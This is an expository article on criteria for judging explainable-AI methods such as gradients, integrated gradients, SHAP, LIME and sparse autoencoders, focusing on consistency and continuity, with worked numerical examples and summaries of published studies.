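# Consistency, continuity and contrastivity as criteria for explanation methods, and the problem of choosing among them

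## What explanation methods produce and why they are judged by properties

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model gave a particular output. Many models in use are neural networks whose outputs depend on millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell the reason for an output by reading those numbers. Researchers have therefore built hundreds of methods that produce something people can read, such as a heatmap over a photograph, a ranked list of features, or a sentence. Deciding which of these methods to believe has been harder, because there is rarely a known right explanation to compare with. Researchers usually name properties that a good explanation should have, such as being the same when the same case is explained twice, and check for those.

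A model is a function f that takes an input x, such as a loan application, and returns an output f(x), such as a credit score. An explanation method takes the model, and usually one input, and returns an explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation broadly, as any presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. The most common kind in the literature it reviewed was the feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output.

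### The main methods

The simplest feature attribution is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one measures how fast the output would change if a single feature moved slightly while the others stayed fixed. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), computing all of them takes one or a few passes through the network, whereas methods that alter the input need a number of runs that grows with the number of features. However, the gradient can be zero for a feature that contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays constant. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although only x can have raised the output.

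Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, say). The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat-topped network, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so x receives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. Integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), and this property is summation to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives local accuracy, completeness and efficiency as names for the same requirement, but other authors use "completeness" for something else.

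SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, comes from game theory. The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, divides a team's winnings by letting the players join in every possible order and averaging what each one adds on arrival. In SHAP the players are the n features, and v(S) is the output to expect from the model when only the features in the set S are known:

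φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its expected output. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ values of v, so programs estimate the result from samples when there are more than about twenty features.

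*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains an output by imitating the model near one input. LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It deletes random words from a text, or greys out random patches of an image, and records what the model returns for each altered copy. It then fits a simple model g to these results, giving the copies closest to the original the most influence. The simple model is usually linear with only a handful of non-zero weights, and its weights are the explanation. LIME picks the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where f is the original model, L is the error of the imitation, πₓ is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

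A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input rather than a set of scores. The changed input is close to the original but would have received a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest that flips the decision. But they concede that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since some features are easier for a person to change than others, and they often prefer to offer several counterfactuals.

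Much recent research concerns concepts inside large networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the internal activations of the first. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), the autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z = σ(W_e h + b_e), where σ is an activation function and nearly every entry of z is zero. It then rebuilds h from z as closely as it can. Each entry of z is a candidate concept. To interpret it, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most, or intervene on the network along the corresponding direction and watch what changes. The results often look meaningful, though *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) says the technique's efficacy is still under debate. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and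 colleagues (2026) criticize the evaluation of sparse autoencoders for relying largely on proxy measures and on looking at examples.

Explanations in words come either from the model itself, along with its output, or from a language model that describes the first model afterwards. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), one model writes a description of each autoencoder feature, and a separate copy ranks the true description against four decoys taken from other features, where guessing would give a mean rank of 3. Success shows that the description fits the images, but not that the network uses the concept to reach its outputs. Few metrics exist for explanations in words. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorted the published metrics into 41 groups and found direct support in the literature for applying only two of them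 to such explanations.

### One score, two rankings

These methods can disagree even on a model with two features. Suppose the score is 2a + b, with a = 1 and b = 3, so the score is 5. The gradient is (2, 1), which ranks a first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give (2, 3), which ranks b first. SHAP also gives (2, 3) if both features average zero and are independent, because Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear model multiplies each feature's weight by its difference from its average. LIME would give the same result if "deleting" a feature meant setting it to zero and there were no penalty for complexity.

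These results are all correct, but they answer different questions. The gradient shows which feature would move the score more per unit of change. Integrated gradients and SHAP show how much each feature contributed to the 5 points, compared with a case that scores 0. Suppose a lender requires a score of 6. Reaching it takes an increase of half a unit in a alone or one unit in b alone, so a counterfactual explanation that made the smallest change to a single feature would name a, which SHAP ranks second.

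Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with an investment example. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. Someone with new money to invest should look at the multipliers and choose the second. But an investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second gets $105,000 of the final $115,000 from the first. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, but its total implies $10,000.) *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes calling what the gradient measures "sensitivity" and what integrated gradients measure "saliency".

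The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. If cases with b = 3 were the norm and the baseline were a = 0, b = 3, integrated gradients for the same score and the same case would be (2, 0), and a would rank first. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect for the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where integrated gradients split the credit equally from a baseline of (0, 0) but give all of it to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0). For nonlinear models, SHAP and integrated gradients can differ even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate both for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give everything to the first input, while Shapley values give each input a half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution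 is free of assumptions, and they want authors to report the baseline and similar choices along with the heatmap.

### Why there is rarely a right answer to check against

The whole 2a + b model fits on one line, so anyone can verify both answers. Verifying an explanation of a large network would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation method was supposed to supply.

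Inspecting an explanation by eye does not show whether it is correct. Suppose that a heatmap for a picture of a dog highlights the grass. The model may be flawed and rely on the grass, as the heatmap shows, or it may rely on the dog and the heatmap is wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a sensible-looking heatmap is ambiguous too, since a flawed model and a flawed method can together produce one. Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to test attributions by experiment. One common test alters the top-ranked pixels and measures the drop in the model's score, but the score may drop only because the altered images look nothing like the images the network was trained on. They could not think of a test that separated such artefacts from faults in the model or the method.

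Sometimes outside evidence can settle whether an explanation is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the decisive words. The training data showed that this was not a fault in LIME. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned from message headers. Confirming what the explanation suggested took a word count, and for many models no such simple count is available.

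Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The newsgroup explanation was implausible but, judging only by the word count, faithful.

The first obstacle is that we don't know what the model does. The second would remain even if we did, because "why this output?" is more than one question, and 2a + b has at least two correct rankings. Properties help with the first obstacle because researchers can test many of them without knowing the correct explanation. They can run a method twice on one input, change the input slightly, or ask about a different outcome, and then compare the explanations. Some properties can also be proved. For example, a theorem shows that integrated gradients sum to the output, so researchers don't need to test this on each new network. The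 weakness of this approach is that a useless method can still do well. A method that returned the same scores for every input would do perfectly on the first two comparisons.

### Two lists of properties

Inventors of explanation methods each had their own requirements. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations that people can understand and that match the model's behavior near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues derived their method from two axioms. By the early 2020s there were many such lists of requirements, with overlapping contents and conflicting names.

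Nauta and colleagues tried to merge the properties that the conceptual literature proposes for a good explanation. They kept as many as they could, grouped similar ideas that had different names, and tried to keep the groups from overlapping. This left twelve properties, called "Co-12" because their names all begin with "co". They then used the twelve to classify the evaluations in 361 papers from major conferences between 2014 and 2020. The Co-12 list summarizes what scholars have asked of explanations and does not come from a theory or from experiments on which properties help people.

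Dembinsky and colleagues came to the question from the metrics. A metric is a formula or procedure that turns a property into a score, and one property can have many. They collected 362 publications that proposed an original metric or a variant of one, compared the existing lists of properties (the Co-12 among them), and settled on seven "desiderata" that computation alone can measure, at least in principle:

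- Parsimony: the explanation is concise.
- Plausibility: it fits human expectations.
- Coverage: every case gets an explanation.
- Fidelity: it reflects the model's true reasoning.
- Continuity: similar cases get similar explanations.
- Consistency: repeated runs give stable explanations.
- Efficiency: the method is quick and works for a broad range of models.

The table gives the Co-12 in the three groups that Nauta and colleagues use, with the nearest of the seven desiderata beside each.

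| Group | Co-12 property | Meaning | Nearest desideratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model | Fidelity |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | Fidelity |
| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Consistency |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Continuity |
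| Content | Contrastivity | It separates this outcome from others and helps with "why not?" and "what if?" | Plausibility |
| Content | Covariate complexity | How hard its features, and their interactions, are to understand | Parsimony |
| Presentation | Compactness | How long it is | Parsimony |
| Presentation | Composition | How its format and organisation present it | None |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes a measure of certainty, and how accurate that is | None |
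| User | Context | How far it suits the user's needs | None |
| User | Coherence | How well it agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs | Plausibility |
| User | Controllability | Whether the user can correct it or interact with it | None |

Four of the Co-12 properties have no counterpart because Dembinsky and colleagues deliberately dropped them. They regard composition as a matter of format and think controllability can only be measured by testing with users. They consider context too subjective for a formula, although they think plausibility covers most of it. They treat a confidence score as extra information that would itself need evaluating. They also include coverage and efficiency, which are not among the Co-12. Nauta and colleagues left out running time because they judged that it does not directly affect the quality of an explanation.

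Nauta and colleagues classify contrastivity as part of an explanation's content, alongside correctness. Dembinsky and colleagues place it under plausibility, because people expect an explanation to be specific to the case it explains. Under this second reading, an explanation that fails to distinguish two outcomes goes against human intuition but doesn't necessarily misdescribe the model. The lists also differ on consistency. Nauta and colleagues' Co-12 list extends it to pairs of models that compute the same function, while Dembinsky and colleagues require only repeatable results.

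### Three levels of evaluation

A property is distinct from the way to test it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) introduced the standard classification of tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They objected that evaluation in the field mostly came down to "you'll know it when you see it", and they distinguished three levels of evaluation by who takes part and in what task.

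An application-grounded test is an experiment in which the intended users do the real task with explanations. If a system is meant to help doctors with diagnosis, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the experimenter might measure whether they catch more errors. Experts may do a shortened version of the task to save time. Doshi-Velez and Kim say experimenters should also compare the results with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people with the same task. Application-grounded tests are slow and expensive, but they directly measure how well the system serves its purpose.

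In a human-grounded test, people, usually lay people, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would alter it. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find than specialists, and the experimenter can control conditions such as time pressure. These tests suit general questions about the quality of explanations that aren't tied to a particular application.

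A functionally-grounded test involves no people. A computer calculates a score from a formal definition that serves as a proxy for quality, such as the number of features in an explanation or the change in an attribution after a small change in the input. The metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues collected are all of this type. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such tests most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or the proxy. They also saw a use for them when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. One open problem they listed was which proxies suit which real applications.

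## Consistency: the same case should get the same explanation

Researchers use the word "consistency" for four different demands, and a method can meet one while failing another, so explaining a case twice and comparing the results is not a complete test. In the table, e(f, x) is the explanation of model f at input x. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, such as a network's initial weights. v(S) is the expected output from the SHAP formula, v′(S) is the expected output for a second model f′, and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i.

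| Demand | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Determinism | e₁(f, x) = e₂(f, x) for any two runs of the method |
| Implementation invariance | If f(z) = g(z) for every input z, then e(f, x) = e(g, x) |
| Agreement across retraining | e(f₁, x) ≈ e(f₂, x) if f₁ and f₂ differ only in the seed used for training |
| Monotonicity | If v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x) |

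In these terms, Nauta and colleagues ask for determinism and implementation invariance in their Co-12 list, while Dembinsky and colleagues ask for only the first in theirs. Nauta and colleagues report that Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) ask for implementation invariance, and that Atanasova and colleagues (2020) ask for agreement across retraining when the retrained models follow the same reasoning path. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg and Lee gave the name "consistency" to the last demand in the table, which game theorists call monotonicity.

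### Repeated runs on one model

The gradient is deterministic because computing it involves no random step. Integrated gradients are also deterministic if the program evaluates the gradient at fixed points along the path. LIME is not, because it fits its simple model to randomly altered copies of the input.

LIME can explain the same prediction differently depending on which altered copies of the text it samples. Suppose a model of film reviews returns 1 for "not bad" and 0 if either word is missing. LIME fits g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂, where z₁ is 1 if a copy keeps "not" and 0 otherwise, and z₂ is defined the same way for "bad". Suppose it has no complexity penalty and uses only two altered copies besides the original. If those copies are "not" alone and the empty text, the only exact fit gives "not" a weight of 0 and "bad" a weight of 1. If they are "bad" alone and the empty text, the weights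 are swapped. With all four possible texts, equally weighted, each word gets 1/2.

A thirty-word text has more than a billion possible copies, so LIME uses only a sample of them. The random error in the weights is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many runs of the model. The list of top words may still change between runs of LIME if two words have nearly equal weights and the list has room for only one of them. Larger samples also don't reduce the error that comes from using a linear form. In the "not bad" case, the fit to all four texts has φ₀ = −1/4, so it predicts 3/4 for the original text, where the model returns 1.

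Fixing the seed makes every run identical, but the explanation still depends on which seed was chosen. If the seed happens to produce the first of the two samples above, LIME will credit "bad" every time, even though it would have credited "not" with a different seed. A fixed seed lets an auditor reproduce the explanation that a customer received, but it also hides the disagreement between seeds that would have warned the user. It seems better to run the method with several seeds, report the spread, and add samples until the spread is small compared with the differences between features. Nauta and colleagues found that authors usually treat determinism as a design choice and discuss it only in words, if at all.

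### Two networks that compute the same function

Implementation invariance is a stronger demand, because it compares explanations of different networks. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with these two, where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, the two inner expressions are equal. If x₁ is below 1, neither inner expression is positive, so both networks return 0. So f and g agree on every input.

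Both networks return 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, both outputs stay at 0 for the first half, and both gradients are (1, −1) in the second half. The integrated gradients are therefore 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for x₁ and 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5 for x₂ in both networks.

DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation at the baseline, gives f and g different attributions. In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises by 2 (from −1 to 1) but its output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the inner ReLU reduces the contribution of x₁ to 2. The outer ReLU then leaves both contributions unchanged, so the attributions are 2 and −1.

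This happens because DeepLIFT uses ratios of finite changes, and the chain rule does not hold for these in general. It does hold for gradients, so they depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues think dependence on the implementation matters because training can end at either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on where it started. They also note that LIME satisfies implementation invariance, since it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. But its random sampling can still produce two different explanations of the same network, as in the "not bad" case.

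A researcher who wants to know how a network works could object that explanations of f and g should differ, because f subtracts 1 after its first ReLU and g subtracts it before. Nauta and colleagues report Montavon's reply that implementation invariance is still desirable for methods that use a model's internals, but that a test of it should not change the actual function. The reply seems right for feature attributions. An attribution to x₁ is a claim about the effect of x₁ on the output, which is the same in f and g, and nobody could learn from DeepLIFT's numbers where the subtraction happens. But the objection holds for explanations of the mechanism itself, such as a description of what each neuron computes, which would be wrong if it were identical for f and g.

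Implementation invariance applies only to models that give the same output for every input. According to Nauta and colleagues, Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier one can construct another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two classifiers may differ on inputs outside the data.

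### A constant shift of the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues proposed a related test. They add a constant m to every input and cancel it in the first layer by changing the bias from b₁ to b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm, where w is the vector of weights. The first layer then computes wᵀ(x + m) + b₂ = wᵀx + b₁, as before, so the outputs of the later layers don't change either. The explanations should therefore stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance. It differs slightly from implementation invariance because the modified network takes shifted inputs.

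With one feature and m = −1, the first network could be 2x and the second 2x + 2. An input of 1 to the first network becomes 0 for the second, and both return 2. The gradient is 2 for both networks. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common way to make heatmaps, gives 2 for the first network and 0 for the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same two results. If the baseline is instead the lowest value in the data (say 0 before the shift and −1 after it), they give 2 for both networks.

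Kindermans and colleagues found this pattern when they compared two versions of a handwritten-digit classifier, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Both versions gave identical gradient heatmaps, but their heatmaps differed for gradient times input and for integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline gave the same heatmap for both. When the researchers instead shifted the inputs by a picture of checkered boxes, the heatmaps from the black baseline changed too, and showed the boxes.

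The baseline is more at fault here than integrated gradients. Zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two heatmaps come from comparing the digit with different images. If the user adds m to the baseline as well, x − x′ stays the same, and so do the gradients along the path. This works for the checkered boxes too. Anyone who changes how a program prepares its data therefore needs to convert the baseline too.

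### When a model relies more on a feature

Monotonicity concerns two models that compute different functions. If a feature adds at least as much to the second model's output as to the first's, whichever other features are known, its attribution should not be lower in the second model. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used two decision trees that predict a score from fever and cough to show that standard attributions for decision trees violate this.

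The first tree returns 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The second returns 10 more for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more in it. Each combination of symptoms occurs in a quarter of the patients. The first tree splits on fever and then on cough, while the second splits on cough first. The standard "path" method follows a patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the expected score at its split. For a patient with both symptoms, the expected score in the first tree rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and then to 80 at the cough split. In the second tree, it rises from 25 to 50 at the cough split and then to 90 at the fever split.

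| Method | First tree: fever | First tree: cough | Second tree: fever | Second tree: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Under the path method, the credit given to cough falls from 40 to 25, although the second tree relies on cough more. The method uses only the order in which the tree happens to split on the features, and the later split gets more of the credit for their combined effect. SHAP averages over both orders, and its credit for cough rises from 30 to 35.

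Lundberg and Lee adapted a theorem from game theory to show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they sum to the output, assign zero to absent features, and satisfy monotonicity. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the result. The theorem applies only once someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent. A different definition changes v(S) and therefore the Shapley values. The theorem also concerns exact values, so SHAP values estimated from samples can still differ between runs.

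Lundberg and Lee offer some evidence that the choice of attribution method matters in practice. They grouped 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study by the attributions for each person's predicted cognitive score. Groups based on SHAP values accounted for more of the variation in the actual scores than groups based on path attributions did, but this doesn't show that monotonicity was the reason.

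### Retrained models

Suppose a data set records height in both centimetres and inches. Two training runs might produce different models, one that uses the centimetres and one that uses the inches. The models make the same predictions for every real person, but their explanations should differ, because changing the centimetres alone would affect only the first model's output. A method that named the same column for both models would be wrong about one of them.

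This is why Atanasova and colleagues require consistent explanations only for models that follow the same reasoning path. But checking whether models do so requires the knowledge that explanations are supposed to provide. Without this condition, the requirement can be impossible to meet, because faithful rankings of features provably cannot always be stable across retraining. Nauta and colleagues mix up the two cases when they list a test of "implementation invariance" that compares attributions across random initialisations of a model. Networks trained from different starting weights need not compute the same function, so a low score on that test doesn't by itself count against the explanation method.

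If explanations also disagree when the method runs twice on one fixed model, or on two networks that compute the same function, the disagreement comes from the method. Otherwise researchers have to examine how the models behave. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) did this in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* for models that predict California house prices and red wine quality. A Rashomon set contains the models that fit the same data about equally well but compute different functions. From 85 candidates, the researchers kept those within 15% of the lowest error, which left 16 models for house prices and 27 for wine quality.

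SHAP's top feature differed between models in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. In those cases, Spieker and colleagues shifted each top feature by a fixed amount and checked whether each model reacted more strongly than the other to its own top feature. The check failed 76% of the time for houses and 66% for wine, which is close to what random attributions would produce. Spieker and colleagues suggest these disagreements are often artefacts of the explanation method.

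That may be too harsh on SHAP. Their check measures sensitivity, whereas SHAP measures contribution relative to an average case, and the 2a + b example showed that the two can rank features differently when both are correct. LIME's top feature differed in only 3% of comparisons for houses and under 1% for wine, but this consistency isn't necessarily a good sign. One feature may really dominate, or LIME may smooth over real differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues leave the question open.

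### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

The explanations a sparse autoencoder gives can depend on the random seed used to train it. The language model being explained stays fixed, so disagreement between seeds can't be attributed to a change in that model. It is a failure of determinism in the explanation method, which includes a training run.

Researchers compare two autoencoders by the direction in activation space that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Two features with a cosine similarity of 1 have the same direction, and several studies count 0.7 or more as a match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired features one to one and also required their encoder weights to match. They concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

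Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, answered that much better agreement is attainable and that the field should make it a priority. Their score is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing M of the n features in two dictionaries (a dictionary is the set of an autoencoder's feature directions):

(1/n) max_M Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|, summed over the pairs (i, j) in M

They also give conditions under which the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its features. The main condition is that no two sparse combinations of features produce the same activation.

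Three studies measured agreement in more detail. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). Choi, Lim and colleagues replaced the encoder's single pass with a separate optimisation for every input (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026). Lim, Dasari and colleagues varied k, the number of features that may be active at once in the popular "TopK" design (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

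| Study | Model explained | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Features shared by two seeds | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Features shared by two seeds | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | A language model | Average similarity of paired features | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Features that reappear in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
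| Choi and colleagues | Four vision and language models | Average similarity of paired features | 0.84 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | Features found in both of two other runs | 64% (k = 64), 56% (k = 128), 3% (k = 256) |

The rows are not directly comparable. An average similarity of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of features recur. The autoencoders also differ in size, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger ones. The 3% figure is low partly because only 21% of the features at k = 256 fired often enough to count as live.

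The design of the autoencoder makes a large difference to consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in an older type, which penalises activity instead of capping it, 81% of features were stable and almost none failed to recur. But it accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK with k = 64. Longer training helped, but about 8% of TopK features still almost never recurred after 10 billion tokens.

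Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing features that fail to recur did little harm to the reconstruction or to the language model's predictions, much less than removing stable features did. As a group, though, these features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise. Different autoencoders often seem to represent this shared region with different axes. An explanation that names a single such feature then depends on the seed, even if the region is the same across seeds.

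Automatic descriptions of the features are a good predictor of which ones will recur. Gerasimov and colleagues found that descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 told the two groups apart with 88% accuracy. But a clear description does not guarantee that a feature will recur. Paulo and Belrose found features with clear, high-scoring descriptions that were missing from the other autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of those features could still score well, but few of the features recurred across seeds, so the stability test revealed a failure that was not apparent from the descriptions.

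Recurrence is weaker evidence of truth than this might suggest. In artificial data with known features, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across seeds and recovery of the true dictionary, though they say agreement alone does not establish recovery. The agreement score can also mislead. On activations from CLIP, an image model, a version of their method scored 0.85 even though 5,564 of its 12,288 features were duplicates. Removing nearly all the duplication lowered the score to 0.78, but the resulting dictionary was more useful.

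Training many autoencoders to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single run, and their classifier ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how closely other features' directions surround a feature's own. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, although they had expected every run to find the isolated ones. All their runs saw the training data in the same order, which they think probably made the features easier to match.

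## Continuity: similar cases should get similar explanations

Continuity requires a method to give similar explanations for two slightly different inputs that the model treats alike, whereas consistency compares two explanations of the same input. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imagine a doctor who looks at the highlighted part of a tissue image to see why a model classified it as malignant. If another image looks the same and gets the same classification but has a different part highlighted, the doctor can't use the highlight to decide where to take a biopsy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, add that people may use the explanation of one case to predict what the model will do in similar cases, which only works if the explanation stays roughly the same across them.

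Many papers call this property "stability", a word with at least two other meanings. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) uses it for agreement between repeated runs of an explainer on the same input. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses it to mean that adding more features to those in the explanation rarely changes the prediction.

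### Measuring how fast explanations change

Let e(x) be the explanation of a fixed model at input x. The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

The bars denote the length of a vector. A high value means poor continuity, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say no single value is ideal for every purpose, so they only compare methods with each other.

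That comparison depends on units. Doubling every attribution doubles L(x), so a method that produces larger numbers looks less continuous even if its rankings never change. The distance between two loan applicants likewise depends on whether the data record income in pounds or thousands of pounds.

The choice of neighbourhood also matters. Searching everywhere within ε of x assumes that every point there is a possible case, which is false for categories such as the type of a criminal charge. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare x only with real cases from the test set. The result then depends on who is in the data, and an unusual person may have no neighbours. In their other experiments they let each feature move by up to 0.1 independently, because this is easier to search. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 produces a Euclidean distance of 2.8, so "within 0.1"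 can include rather distant images.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division and use the maximum sensitivity:

S(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions within distance r of an input x. It is never more than r times the largest Lipschitz ratio in the same neighbourhood. It has the advantage of staying finite whenever the attributions are bounded, while the ratio can grow without limit for the gradients of ReLU networks. Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity by sampling random points near x, which can miss the point where the attributions change most.

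Neither formula requires the model to treat x and x′ alike. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They compare only inputs with the same predicted class, and they divide the relative change in the explanation by one of three quantities:

- Relative input stability divides by the relative change in the input.
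- Relative representation stability divides by the relative change in the network's internal state.
- Relative output stability divides by the change in the logits, the raw scores behind the predicted class.

In each case, if the denominator is close to zero, a small constant replaces it. Agarwal and colleagues show why the predicted class alone is not enough. In a small network that separates two rings of points, some altered inputs kept their class even though their internal states moved close to those of the other class. But dividing by the internal state can give identical explanations different scores, because two networks that compute the same function can have different internal states.

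Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on credit, bail and income data, using 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 cases. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added, was the most stable on average under the versions of the measure that use the model's internal state or logits.

### The larger of two numbers

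The model max(a, b) returns the larger of its two inputs. It returns 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), which are only 0.014 apart. The table shows how three explanations change between these two points, with a baseline of zero for the last two explanations.

| Method | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) | Change in explanation ÷ change in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
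| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| SHAP | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |

At the first point, a adds 1.00 if it joins first and 0.01 if it joins second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 0.505. For positive inputs, the SHAP ratio never exceeds about 1.15, however close together the points are. The gradient's ratio has no upper limit, because two points on opposite sides of the line a = b can be arbitrarily close.

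The maximum sensitivity of the gradient at (1.00, 0.99) depends on the radius. The line a = b is 0.007 away, so the sensitivity is 0 for a radius of 0.005 and 1.41 for a radius of 0.02. Relative output stability has a different problem, because the output doesn't change here and the denominator is just the small constant. If that constant is 0.0001, SHAP's change of about 2% in each attribution gives a score of 283, which looks very unstable.

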